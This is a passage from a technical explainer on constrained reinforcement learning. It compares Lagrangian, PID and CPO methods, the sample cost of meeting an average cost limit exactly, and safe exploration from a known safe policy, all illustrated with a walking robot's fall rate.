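The designer chooses the K's. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method. The proportional term responds to the current excess cost and vanishes when the excess does, which damps the oscillations. The derivative term raises the multiplier whenever the cost is rising, even while it is still under the limit.

In the robot example, K_I stays at 10,000 and we add a K_P of 20,000. After the first update, the running total contributes 170 to λ, as before, and the proportional term adds 40, so λ is 210, which is already enough to discourage the short route. Over the first five updates, p falls from 0.600 to 0.580, 0.544, 0.519 and then 0.507, and λ settles close to 200.

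The evidence is mixed on how much PID control helps in practice. Stooke and colleagues report lower violations in every task they studied over a wide range of step sizes. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and the ordinary method, even after a lot of tuning. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) found that PID reduces the swings but needs careful tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this approach with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and treats both PID and the ordinary method as special cases.

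The designer now has to choose a starting λ and some step sizes instead of a penalty. The documentation for *Lagrangian Methods* in the OmniSafe software library warns that large values may lead to low reward and small ones to violations. Units still matter. Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the right λ 10 times as large, and the controller settings must change with it. Stooke and colleagues largely removed this problem by rescaling the cost update to match the size of the reward update.

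### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimization (CPO) predicts the cost of each new policy before adopting it. It also recalculates the weight placed on cost at every update, instead of carrying it over from the previous one.

A prediction based on data from the old policy is reliable only if the new policy is similar. CPO therefore restricts each update to a trust region, the set of policies whose average divergence from the old one is at most κ. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies choose actions with identical probabilities.) Within this region, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted return, subject to

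C(π_old) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d.

Here A_C, the cost advantage, is how much more future cost an action brings in a given state than the old policy's average behaviour. The average E uses the new policy's actions but the states the old policy visits, because the algorithm has data on those states.

Even this is too slow to solve exactly for a neural network, so CPO replaces the predicted cost with a straight line. If θ stands for the network's parameters and b for the slope of the cost, the constraint becomes

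C(π_old) − d + b·(θ_new − θ_old) ≤ 0.

Suppose the walking robot is at p = 0.6, where its cost is 0.002 over the limit. The slope of the cost is 0.02, so p must fall by at least 0.1. If the trust region allows changes of up to 0.2, CPO moves to p = 0.5 and no lower, because a lower p would earn less reward. If the region allows only 0.05, no permitted policy meets the constraint. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces cost as much as the region allows. This brings p to 0.55, and the next update brings it to 0.5.

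Achiam and colleagues describe CPO as having "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". If an update solves the trust-region problem exactly, before the straight-line simplification, they prove that

C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2κ) γ M / (1 − γ)²,

where M is the new policy's average cost advantage, ignoring sign, in the state where it is largest. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400 times M. If M were only 0.01, the theorem would allow an excess of 14 falls per run, for a robot that can fall at most once. "Near" is generous here.

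"Constrained Policy Optimization" also derives an update that provably never breaks the limit if the first policy is feasible and the estimates are exact. This update penalizes any difference between the new policy and the old one. Its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1, so CPO gives up the strict guarantee to learn faster.

The practical algorithm weakens the bound further. It estimates costs and slopes from a limited number of runs, uses the straight line in place of the true cost, and solves part of the problem only approximately. A final check shortens the step until the constraint appears to hold, but it relies on the same estimates. The theorem also doesn't cover recovery steps. These gaps are presumably why Wachi and colleagues list no safety guarantee for CPO. Achiam and colleagues knew about the gaps and included a margin in most of their experiments by adding the predicted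 chance of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost of being in one.

In the original paper's tests, CPO usually kept the cost near the limit, while a Lagrangian method over- and under-corrected. In one case, the Lagrangian agent looked safe until around update 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the penalty weight could adjust. Later comparisons were less favorable to CPO. Stooke and colleagues cite tests in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better, and *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark, found that on complicated robots, CPO-type methods tended to keep reward high at the expense of safety.

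### The average policy and the last one

Many convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods apply to the mixture policy, which nobody uses. For each run, this policy picks one of the policies produced during training at random and follows it. After enough updates, the mixture policy's return is within ε of the best return, and it exceeds the limit by at most ε.

The average is easier to keep near the limit than each individual policy is, because the robot's policies swing above and below the limit and the differences offset each other. Over the first ten updates of the plain Lagrangian method, expected falls average 0.01003 per run, against a limit of 0.01. But the policy from the second update has 0.0132 expected falls, so anyone who stops training there and deploys it exceeds the limit by 32%. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*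 (2023) says that oscillation in such methods keeps individual policies from being even approximately feasible.

Deploying the mixture requires storing every policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that practitioners use the final policy instead and lose the guarantee. A proof of last-iterate convergence would restore the guarantee by showing that the policies themselves converge.

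*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proved this for problems with one constraint. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, extended it to several. Both add friction in another way, called regularisation. The policy gets a small bonus for randomness, and λ shrinks slightly at every update:

λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(C(π) − d)).

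The number τ sets the strength of both effects. It also leaves the policy slightly above the limit, because the formula gives C(π) − d = τλ once λ stops changing. With λ near 200, a τ of 0.000001 leaves an excess of 0.0002 falls, or 2% of the robot's limit. A smaller τ reduces the excess, but it also reduces the friction, so learning takes longer. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) counters the excess with a safety margin that shrinks as learning goes on.

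*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single-loop method needs roughly on the order of 1/ε^3.5 policy updates to reach these guarantees, compared with 1/ε^10 for Müller and colleagues' method. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of updates by about 11 instead of about 1,000. The proof also does not need the assumption, common in earlier work, that a run might start in any state.

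The same group's augmented Lagrangian method adds a squared penalty on constraint violations to the usual Lagrange multiplier term. Its guaranteed convergence is slower, at 1/ε^6, but the method also runs with large neural networks, where its results were comparable to those of PPO-Lag and CPO. The proofs cover small problems and a simple class of policies, not those networks. This is progress on the theory, but anyone who deploys the last policy from a large training run still has to test it.

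*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes use of the swings. It gives an example in which no weighting of the rewards leads an agent to the best constrained policy. Its solution is to include λ in the agent's state and keep updating λ after training. The walking robot would take the short route whenever λ was below 200 and the long route otherwise. Each short walk would raise λ and each long walk would lower it, so over time the robot would split its walks evenly between the two routes and its average would meet the limit.

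### What the methods need, and what they leave open

These methods need only a way to run the policy and a number for the cost at each step. They don't need a model of the environment or a list of safe actions, and most don't need a safe policy to start from.

However, sampled costs are noisy. Suppose the owner measures each of the robot's policies over 1,000 runs. At p = 0.6 she should expect 12 falls, which is over the limit of 10, but about a quarter of the time she would see fewer than 10 and lower λ when she should raise it. Ten updates would take 10,000 runs and cause about 100 falls before she had a finished policy.

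The theory usually doesn't rule out those falls. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs have relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy, which implies that many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. CPO is designed to reduce violations during training, but its practical version doesn't guarantee this.

These methods also guarantee nothing about a single run, since they limit an average. *Saute RL* reports costs from training a simulated car to reach a goal. Under CPO, the average cost was about 17, but the worst 1% of runs cost 73 or more. Under PID control, the average was lower, about 14, but the worst 1% of runs cost 83 or more.

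A good argument for Lagrangian methods is that the alternatives require things that designers often don't have. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes Lagrangian methods as dominant in model-free safe reinforcement learning, and notes that methods with formal guarantees often rely on restrictive assumptions, such as a feasible policy at the start. A designer with a complicated robot and a neural network may have no such policy and no equations for the robot's motion, but she can nearly always count how often the robot falls. Lagrangian methods also work with large networks and need little code beyond that of an ordinary algorithm.

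The defence is strongest when training takes place in a simulator, where the only loss from 100 falls is computing time. The designer can also test the final policy over many thousands of simulated runs and discard it if it exceeds the limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei wrote in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most people train agents in simulators. But they expected training to move into the real world, because some things are hard to simulate, such as how people respond to an AI system.

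## What does it cost to meet an average limit exactly rather than nearly?

A policy trained with a Lagrangian method usually ends up a little above or below its limit. If the robot's owner tests the final policy over many simulated runs and finds 0.0103 falls per run, against a limit of 0.01, the policy fails strict feasibility but meets relaxed feasibility as long as her tolerance is at least 0.0003. Although this difference is small, requiring the exact limit can multiply the data an algorithm needs by thousands.

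### The two targets

Let R* be the highest return of any policy that meets the limit d, and let ε be a small error that the user picks. Vaswani and colleagues add a demand on the return of the learned policy π to each way of meeting the limit:

- relaxed feasibility: R(π) ≥ R* − ε and C(π) ≤ d + ε
- strict feasibility: R(π) ≥ R* − ε and C(π) ≤ d

Both versions let the return fall short by ε, so "strict" applies only to the limit on cost. The return condition makes strict feasibility hard. An owner who knew the long route was safe could meet her limit by always sending the robot that way, but the robot would then earn 6 instead of 8.

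The algorithm must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user also chooses δ. When it fails, even a "strict" algorithm may return a policy that breaks the limit, without any warning. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so cutting the chance of failure from 1% to 0.01% at most doubles it.

The limit still applies only to an average. The fair coin is strictly feasible, but the robot falls in 1% of runs, and more data wouldn't prevent those falls.

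### Tightening the limit

The owner doesn't know that the short route's fall rate is 2%, so she has to estimate it from trial walks. Suppose her estimate is 2%, but the rate could be as high as 2.5% given her data. If she uses the fair coin, the robot could average 0.0125 falls per run, which breaks the limit. To be sure of meeting the limit, she must plan for the higher rate. The probability p of taking the short route then has to satisfy 0.025p ≤ 0.01, so the robot may take it at most 40% of the time, for a return of 7.6.

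If the true rate is 2% after all, this policy has 0.008 expected falls. She has in effect tightened her limit by 0.002 and given up 0.4 as a result. This matches the earlier Lagrange multiplier of 200, since 0.002 × 200 = 0.4.

With a tolerance of 0.005 falls, she could have kept the fair coin, because even at the higher rate it gives 0.0125 expected falls and she now accepts 0.015. Her uncertainty about the rate would then not have reduced the return. If she knew that the true rate was 2%, she could use the tolerance to raise the return to 9 by sending the robot along the short route 75% of the time. It would then fall in 1.5% of runs.

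More data reduces the loss from tightening, but slowly. Estimating a 2% rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 walks on the short route to get within half a percentage point, and about 75,000 to get within a tenth of a point. With the larger sample, the owner could plan for a rate of 2.1% and earn about 7.9, so 25 times as much data cuts her loss from 0.4 to about 0.1.

### An algorithm for both targets

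Vaswani and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for any problem with a finite list of S states and A actions. They assume a simulator that can start in any state, try any action and report the next state. Theorists call this a generative model. The rewards and costs at each step lie between 0 and 1, and the algorithm knows them, so it only has to learn how the environment moves. It works as follows:

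1. For each of the S × A pairs of state and action, draw N samples of the next state. The observed frequencies form a model of the environment.
2. Add a tiny random bonus to each reward, so that no two actions tie for best.
3. Change the limit. For relaxed feasibility, loosen it to d + 3ε/8. For strict feasibility, tighten it to d − Δ, where Δ is a small margin.
4. Solve the changed problem inside the model by updating the policy and the Lagrange multiplier λ in turn. Each policy update finds the best policy for the reward r − λc outright, where practical methods take a small step. Each new λ is the nearest value on a fixed grid.
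5. Return the mixture policy made up of all the policies from step 4.

The random bonus and the grid are there for the proof. The algorithm chooses and evaluates its policies using the same samples, so a policy may look good only by luck. Ordinary statistical bounds don't account for this. The grid leaves only finitely many values of λ to check, and the bonus gives each state a clear best action, so that small errors in the model don't keep changing which policy comes out best.

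For relaxed feasibility, three errors must together stay within the tolerance ε. Loosening the limit adds 3ε/8 to the permitted cost, stopping the updates early adds up to ε/4, and the model may underestimate the policy's cost by up to 3ε/8, for a total of at most ε. Loosening the limit also keeps the true best policy feasible in the model if the model overestimates its cost by 3ε/8.

For strict feasibility, the algorithm instead tightens the limit by a margin Δ, from d to d − Δ. The updates may overshoot the tightened limit by up to Δ/5, and the model's estimate of the cost may be off by up to another 4Δ/5, so the policy's true cost is at most d.

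### Where the powers come from

The number of samples depends on how accurate the model must be. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the proof shows that the model misjudges the return or cost of the relevant policies by at most

√(1 / (N(1 − γ)³)).

The cube comes from the length of a run. With discounting, a run in effect lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99, and its total reward or cost is at most 100. A careful argument bounds the combined effect of the model's errors by an amount proportional to 100^1.5/√N, so holding that error fixed and solving for N gives 100³. A cruder bound, which assumes the errors could shift the total by up to 100 at each of 100 steps, would have 100² in place of 100^1.5. Chance can't produce swings that large at every step because the total never exceeds 100.

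For relaxed feasibility, the error has to be about ε. Each pair then needs 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, and all the pairs together need

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

This is the same rate as for a problem with no constraint, so a constraint that the policy only has to nearly meet doesn't worsen the rate. Earlier work had already proved that no algorithm can beat this rate on the unconstrained problem.

Strict feasibility requires the error to be smaller than the margin Δ, and Δ to be small enough that it lowers the return by no more than ε. How much the margin lowers the return depends on the Slater constant ζ, which is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can reach. For the robot, ζ is 0.01 − 0 = 0.01.

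The Slater constant matters because it limits λ, the price of cost. At the right price, no policy can score more than R* once it gets credit for staying below the limit. The safest policy stays below it by ζ, so it scores its own return plus λζ. It follows that

λ ≤ (R* − return of the safest policy) / ζ.

For the robot this gives (8 − 6)/0.01, or 200, which is exactly the price found before. In general, returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so λ is at most 1/((1 − γ)ζ). (The proof uses a bound about twice as large, because the model may understate ζ.) Tightening the limit by Δ then costs up to about Δ/((1 − γ)ζ) in return. To keep this below ε, Δ must be proportional to ε(1 − γ)ζ. Putting Δ in place of ε in the relaxed formula gives

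SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²).

The algorithm needs ζ to set the margin. If ζ is unknown, the algorithm can estimate it to within a factor of two. This takes few extra samples, about a ten-thousandth of the total at γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.

### How large the difference is

Dividing the strict formula by the relaxed one gives 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²), again without constants and logarithms. At γ = 0.99 this is 10,000/ζ²:

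| Slater constant ζ | Strict samples per relaxed sample |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

In the top row, meeting the limit exactly is no harder than nearly meeting it, but that row applies only when the constraint rules out no policies. The total cost of a run can't exceed 100, so ζ can be 100 only if the limit is at least 100, and every policy meets such a limit.

With the robot's ζ of 0.01, the worst-case ratio is 100 million. That figure assumes that up to 100 units of return depend on the constraint, but only 2 units of the robot's return do. Its true Lagrange multiplier is therefore 200, a fiftieth of the worst-case 10,000. The number of samples grows with the square of the multiplier, so the ratio falls by a factor of 2,500, to about 40,000.

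Even that figure is misleading, because it compares strict feasibility with a very lax alternative. Relaxed feasibility is defined with the same ε for return and for cost, so an owner who accepts an error of 0.1 in return must also accept up to 0.11 falls per run, eleven times her limit. Always taking the short route would meet that relaxed limit. Vaswani and colleagues note that the two errors can differ, and for rare accidents they should. An owner who would accept only 0.0005 extra falls needs a model accurate to about 0.0005 anyway. With that model, she could tighten the limit by 0.0005 and meet the original limit exactly, giving up about 0.1 of return. So if her tolerance is already small, meeting the limit exactly may demand little more than nearly meeting it.

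She can also save data by giving up return. With 3,000 walks she could already meet the limit with a return of 7.6. The large numbers apply if she wants to meet the limit exactly and also earn almost as much as if she had known the fall rate from the start. If 0.01 was a round number she picked by intuition, it's hard to see why she should collect much more data to remove the last fraction of a percent. If the limit comes from a contract or a regulation, she has more reason to meet it exactly, but she may still prefer to aim for 0.008 and accept the lower return.

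### Why a better algorithm would not help much

These numbers could have been due to a weakness in one algorithm, so Vaswani and colleagues also prove a lower bound. They illustrate it with a choice between two options, which has the same structure as the robot's problem. One option earns the maximum return and has a cost ζ above the limit, while the other earns nothing and has a cost ζ below it. The best policy picks each option half the time.

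A small error in the estimated risk of the safer route then changes how often the owner can take the other one. If she believed that the long route caused 0.001 falls per run instead of none, she would have to cut the short route from 50% of runs to about 47%, and her return would drop from 8 to about 7.9. With a smaller ζ, the same error would reduce her return more.

The full proof builds SA + 1 problems that are almost identical. In one of them no action stands out, and in each of the others a different action is very slightly better. Without a constraint, an algorithm could often ignore the difference, because it changes the return by much less than ε. With a strict constraint, a slightly better action allows a noticeably different mixture of risky and safe behaviour, so the algorithm has to find out which problem it faces. Any algorithm that succeeds on all of them needs, in the worst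 case, a number of samples proportional to

SA log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²).

This lower bound matches the number of samples the algorithm needs, up to logarithmic factors. An easier problem may need far fewer samples, but no algorithm can do better on every problem when γ is close to 1 and ε is small.

The bound grows without limit as ζ approaches zero. Costs are never negative, so an owner who sets her limit at zero has no slack, and no number of samples can guarantee that she meets it, though this is the guarantee many people would most like to have. Even if she sampled the long route a million times and saw no falls, she couldn't rule out a fall rate of one in a million. To do that, she would need some knowledge of the robot that doesn't come from samples.

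### Several constraints

A robot may have limits on falls, battery use and noise at the same time. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extend the 2022 algorithm to m constraints, each with its own multiplier. Compared with a single constraint, the sample bound is m times as large in the relaxed case and m³ times as large in the strict case, so ten constraints multiply the strict bound by 1,000.

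One factor of m comes from the grid. With m multipliers, the number of combinations of multiplier values that the proof has to cover grows exponentially in m, and the number of samples grows with the logarithm of that number. The other two factors presumably come from the margins. If the algorithm tightens m limits and loses reward for each, every margin has to be about m times smaller.

The cubic growth in m, the number of constraints, is probably not inherent to the problem. Buckley and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm by Bai and colleagues whose strict bound grows linearly in m, though with the sixth power of 1/(1 − γ) instead of the fifth. At γ = 0.99, the older bound is smaller when there are more than ten constraints.

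### Long-run averages

Discounting makes later accidents count for less, which is awkward for a machine that should run for years. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) instead limits the average cost per step over an endless run. This setting has no discount factor γ, so two other quantities measure how long an action's effects last. B bounds the expected time before the system settles into the states it will keep revisiting, and h bounds how much more total reward or cost the agent can collect by starting in one state rather than another.

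Their algorithm needs SA(B + h)/ε² samples for relaxed feasibility and SA(B + h)/(ζ²ε²) for strict feasibility, if the returns don't vary too much under any policy. The extra factor of 1/ζ² is again unavoidable in the worst case. For the part of the bound that involves B, however, the proof covers only algorithms that sample all state-action pairs in a balanced way, so an algorithm that concentrates its samples where they matter might do better.

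The mixture policy is a more serious problem in this setting. Wei and colleagues let the agent draw one policy at the start and follow it forever. In a fleet of 1,000 walking robots, a half-and-half mixture would send about 500 down the short route on every walk. Those robots would keep falling at twice the permitted rate, yet the policy would count as strictly feasible because the average over the random draw meets the limit. Tossing a coin before each walk instead would make every robot's long-run average meet the limit.

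### Learning without a simulator

Access to a simulator that can start in any state is a strong assumption, because a real robot has to reach a state before it can try anything there. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* removes this assumption for runs of fixed length H. The agent needs about SAH³/ε² runs for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) for strict feasibility.

The agent counts what happened after each run but updates its model only when the number of visits to some state and action at a given step has doubled. To encourage exploration, it treats rarely tried actions as more rewarding and less costly than its estimates from the data. This makes it underestimate costs, so early policies may exceed the limit. For strict feasibility, the algorithm tightens the limit by Δ = ζε/(2H) to compensate.

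The fifth power of H comes from the number of runs the margin needs to offset the combined excess due to these underestimates. Over K runs, the excess grows only in proportion to √(SAH³K), while the margin offsets Δ per run, or KΔ in total. The margin's total is larger once K exceeds about SAH³/Δ², and substituting for Δ gives SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²). The lower bound for the simulator setting also applies to online learning, because any online algorithm can be run on a simulator, so one that beat the bound online would beat it there too.

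The algorithm returns a mixture of every policy the agent used while learning. This mixture meets the limit because the later policies make up for the earlier ones. On some runs, the finished robot will therefore follow a policy from its first days of training, when it had learned the least about the danger.

| Setting | Nearly meeting the limit | Exactly meeting it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, one constraint (Vaswani and colleagues) | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples | 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²) |
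| Discounted, m constraints (Buckley and colleagues) | mSA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples | m³SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples | m²/((1 − γ)²ζ²) |
| Long-run average (Wei and colleagues) | SA(B + h)/ε² samples | SA(B + h)/(ζ²ε²) samples | 1/ζ² |
| Online, runs of H steps (*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*) | SAH³/ε² runs | SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) runs | H²/ζ² |

The ratios look different mainly because the costs are on different scales. The largest possible cost, M, is 1/(1 − γ) in the discounted problems, 1 in the long-run average problem and H in the online problem. With a single constraint, the ratio is always 1/(ζ/M)². If the safest policy's cost is below the limit by a tenth of M, meeting the limit exactly takes 100 times as much data as nearly meeting it. If the margin is a hundredth of M, it takes 10,000 times as much.

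All four results are for tabular problems, in which the algorithm keeps a separate estimate for every state and action. A problem with 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 needs on the order of 400 million samples for relaxed feasibility. If ζ = 10, strict feasibility needs on the order of 40 billion. A robot with six joints has a trillion states, even if the angle and speed of each joint are divided into only ten levels. Neural networks handle such problems by generalising from the states in their training data to new ones, but these proofs don't cover neural networks.

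## Can an agent keep within its limits while it is still learning?

The strict guarantee in the last section covers only the finished policy, and an agent can do a lot of harm while learning that policy. The robot would fall about 60 times on average during the 3,000 walks along the short route that it needs to estimate the route's fall rate to within half a percentage point. If its owner allows no falls and knows nothing about the route beforehand, the robot can't try it even once. It would take the long route forever, even if the short one were perfectly safe.

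Müller and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, an agent in an unknown environment can't know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it. A better algorithm can't solve this problem. The owner can therefore accept some breaches during training and try to keep them small, or give the robot some knowledge at the start.

### Two ways of counting breaches

Suppose training lasts K episodes, each of which is one run, and the agent follows policy π_k in episode k. Researchers add up its breaches in two ways:

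net violation = max(0, Σ (C(π_k) − d))

hard violation = Σ max(0, C(π_k) − d)

Net violation lets episodes under the limit offset episodes over it, while hard violation adds up only the excesses. Many papers call these "weak" and "strong" violation. Suppose the robot takes the short route on odd-numbered walks and the long route on even-numbered ones, so its expected falls alternate between 0.02 and 0, against a limit of 0.01. Over 10,000 walks, its net violation is zero, but its hard violation is 50 because it exceeds the limit by 0.01 on 5,000 of them.

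In *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024), Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues object to net violation because a self-driving car can't make up for past crashes by being overly safe later. That is true of any particular crash, but both measures use expected costs, not actual crashes. The expected number of falls over training is at most Kd plus the net violation. The alternating robot and a robot that tosses a fair coin before each walk should both fall about 100 times in 10,000 walks, although only the coin-tossing robot has a hard violation of zero. An owner who cares only about total falls should look at net violation. Hard violation matters more if each episode affects a different person, such as a patient who gains nothing from extra caution with the next patient. It also matters if the owner might stop training at any moment and keep the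 latest policy.

Theorems usually bound how fast the violation grows with K. If it grows more slowly than K, the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. Efroni and colleagues proved in 2020 that hard violation grows no faster than about √K for algorithms that solve a large linear program for the whole policy in each episode. Their Lagrangian algorithms were faster but had a guarantee only for net violation. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* attributes the difference to the swings described earlier.

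Müller and colleagues were the first to prove that an efficient Lagrangian method could learn without relying on cancellation. They combined their damped updates with optimistic estimates of reward and cost, and showed that hard violation over K episodes grows no faster than about K^0.93, which is barely slower than K itself. Halving the average excess takes four times as many episodes at the √K rate and about 20,000 times as many at the K^0.93 rate.

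A bound on hard violation also caps the number of episodes that exceed the limit by a given amount. If the total hard violation is V, at most V/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. The alternating robot has a V of 50, so at most 5,000 of its walks can exceed the limit by 0.01 or more, and exactly 5,000 do. A bound on net violation does not cap the number of such episodes.

Müller and colleagues tested their method on a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The ordinary Lagrangian method kept breaking the limit, while the damped one settled down. A larger step size made the ordinary method's swings faster but no smaller, unlike what Stooke and colleagues saw on their four-legged robot. The ordinary method did better on the net measures. Müller and colleagues chose the damped method's settings by trial and error, because the ones in the theorem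 would have taken very many episodes to show a benefit.

Stradi and colleagues have since reached the √K rate with an efficient method. Their Lagrange multiplier λ is zero if an optimistic estimate of the policy's cost is within the limit and (L + 1)/ζ otherwise, where L is the number of steps in a run and ζ is the Slater constant. For a robot with 100 steps per run and a ζ of 0.01, the higher value is 10,100, about fifty times the true multiplier of 200. The combined reward r − λc can therefore change abruptly from one episode to the next, so they update the policy with a method designed for rewards that an opponent might alter. The designer has to supply ζ but may not know it.

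At the √K rate, the total violation can still grow for as long as training continues. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, give an algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, whose net violation stays below a fixed number however long training lasts. It tightens the limit by a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√k, so later caution offsets earlier breaches. The designer must know how far below the limit some policy stays, but not which policy it is.

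The fixed number can be very large. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and a safe policy whose cost is 1 below the limit, it is on the order of 200 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The agent can exceed the limit by at most 10 in one episode, so this cap on the total excess has no effect for roughly the first 20 million episodes.

### Starting from a safe policy

The robot's owner can do better if she knows that the long route is safe and that the short route causes a fall at most 5% of the time, perhaps because a similar robot has used it. If the robot takes the short route on 20% of its walks, chosen at random, its expected falls per walk are at most 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, which meets the limit from the first day. She learns more about the true rate from each walk on the short route, and as her upper bound on the rate decreases, she can let the robot take that route more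 often.

The table shows what happens if falls occur at exactly the true rate of 2% and she updates the policy only at the points shown.

| Short walks so far | All walks so far | Highest plausible fall rate | Short-route share allowed | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 20% | 6.8 |
| 300 | 1,500 | 3.6% | 28% | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 2.9% | 35% | 7.4 |
| 3,000 | 9,700 | 2.5% | 40% | 7.6 |
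| 75,000 | 190,000 | 2.1% | 48% | 7.9 |

The robot still falls about 60 times in its first 3,000 short walks. What has changed is that it spreads those walks over 9,700 walks in total, for which the limit allows 97 falls. No policy along the way has an expected cost above the limit, so both net and hard violation are zero, provided her upper bound is right each time. (Checking the bound repeatedly gives it more chances to be wrong, so a careful owner would use slightly wider margins than these.)

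The 5% figure helps, but the robot could meet the limit without it. A walk can include at most one fall, so taking the short route on 1% of walks would meet the limit even if the robot fell every time. Knowing that the long route is safe is essential, because without that knowledge the robot's first walk might break the limit whichever route it took.

The safe policy must also cause fewer falls than the limit allows. If the long route caused 0.008 falls per walk, only 0.002 would be left for exploration, and the robot could start with the short route on just under 5% of walks. If the long route used up the whole limit, the robot couldn't explore at all.

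Liu and colleagues extend this idea to any problem with a finite list of states and actions. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, takes as input a safe policy and its expected cost c₀, which must be below d. In each episode it does the following:

1. It estimates the rewards, the costs and the environment's transitions from everything the agent has seen so far.
2. It adds a margin to the estimated cost of each action in each state. The margin is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action there, so unfamiliar actions look expensive.
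3. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward, also larger for unfamiliar actions, so that the agent has a reason to try them.
4. It works out the cost of the safe policy with these margins included. If the result is at least halfway from c₀ to d, the agent follows the safe policy for this episode.
5. Otherwise, the agent follows the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost, margins included, is at most d.

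Step 4 is needed because the margins are so large early in training that no policy appears to meet the limit, not even the safe policy, which is safe by assumption. Following the safe policy for a while shrinks the margins for the states it visits. The agent can then depart from it with a small probability and still meet the limit.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent uses meets the limit. Theorists measure the price of this as regret, the total return the agent loses during training compared with following the best feasible policy from the start. Leaving out logarithms and a term that doesn't depend on K, regret is at most on the order of

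(H³ / (d − c₀)) √(S³AK),

with H steps per episode, S states and A actions. The √K means that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Halving the gap between the safe policy's cost and the limit doubles the bound.

### Caution that prevents learning

Liu and colleagues did not test OptPess-LP, but Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) did in *DOPE*. They found that it stuck to the safe policy for very long stretches, staying safe but learning little, because its margins discouraged exploration so strongly.

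Their own algorithm, DOPE (for "doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration"), keeps the cost margins and the reward bonus and adds a second kind of optimism. The data are usually consistent with many models of how the environment changes. DOPE chooses the pair of policy and model with the best estimated performance, so a policy can qualify if its cost, including the margins, is acceptable under at least one plausible model.

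The proof shows that this choice of model is safe, because the policy's true cost exceeds its cost under the chosen model by at most the margin for uncertain transitions, which DOPE has already added. With high probability, every policy DOPE uses is therefore within the limit. The regret bound is also smaller than Liu and colleagues' by a factor of √S.

DOPE first follows the safe policy for a fixed number of episodes, on the order of S²AH⁴/(d − c₀)². Bura and colleagues tested it on two small problems. One had three states arranged in a circle, and in the other a wireless station had to keep a media player's buffer from running empty while using its fast service an average of at most five times in ten steps. DOPE and OptPess-LP never violated the constraint in either problem, while an optimistic algorithm without cost margins violated it many times. DOPE also began to improve much sooner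 than OptPess-LP.

These results are encouraging, but the method may still need many episodes on the safe policy. The streaming problem has only 21 states and 2 actions, and its safe policy used a fifth of the allowance. For that problem, the formula gives about 550,000 episodes on the safe policy, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. That many episodes is manageable in a simulated media player, but few physical robots will ever complete that many. The costs in both problems were also more like spending from a budget than like accidents, so the tests don't show how the method handles rare, serious harm.

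When there are too many states to list, researchers often assume that rewards and costs are weighted sums of known features of each state and action. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that knowing a safe action then helps less with a limit on a whole episode than with a limit on a single choice. A limit on a whole episode applies to policies, which may be complicated functions of the state, so the agent can't stay near one safe action and widen its choices from there.

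### Limits at every step

Random mixing doesn't work when the limit applies to every step. To explore safely, the agent has to infer the cost of an action it hasn't tried from the costs of actions it has tried. It can do this only if those costs are related in a known way.

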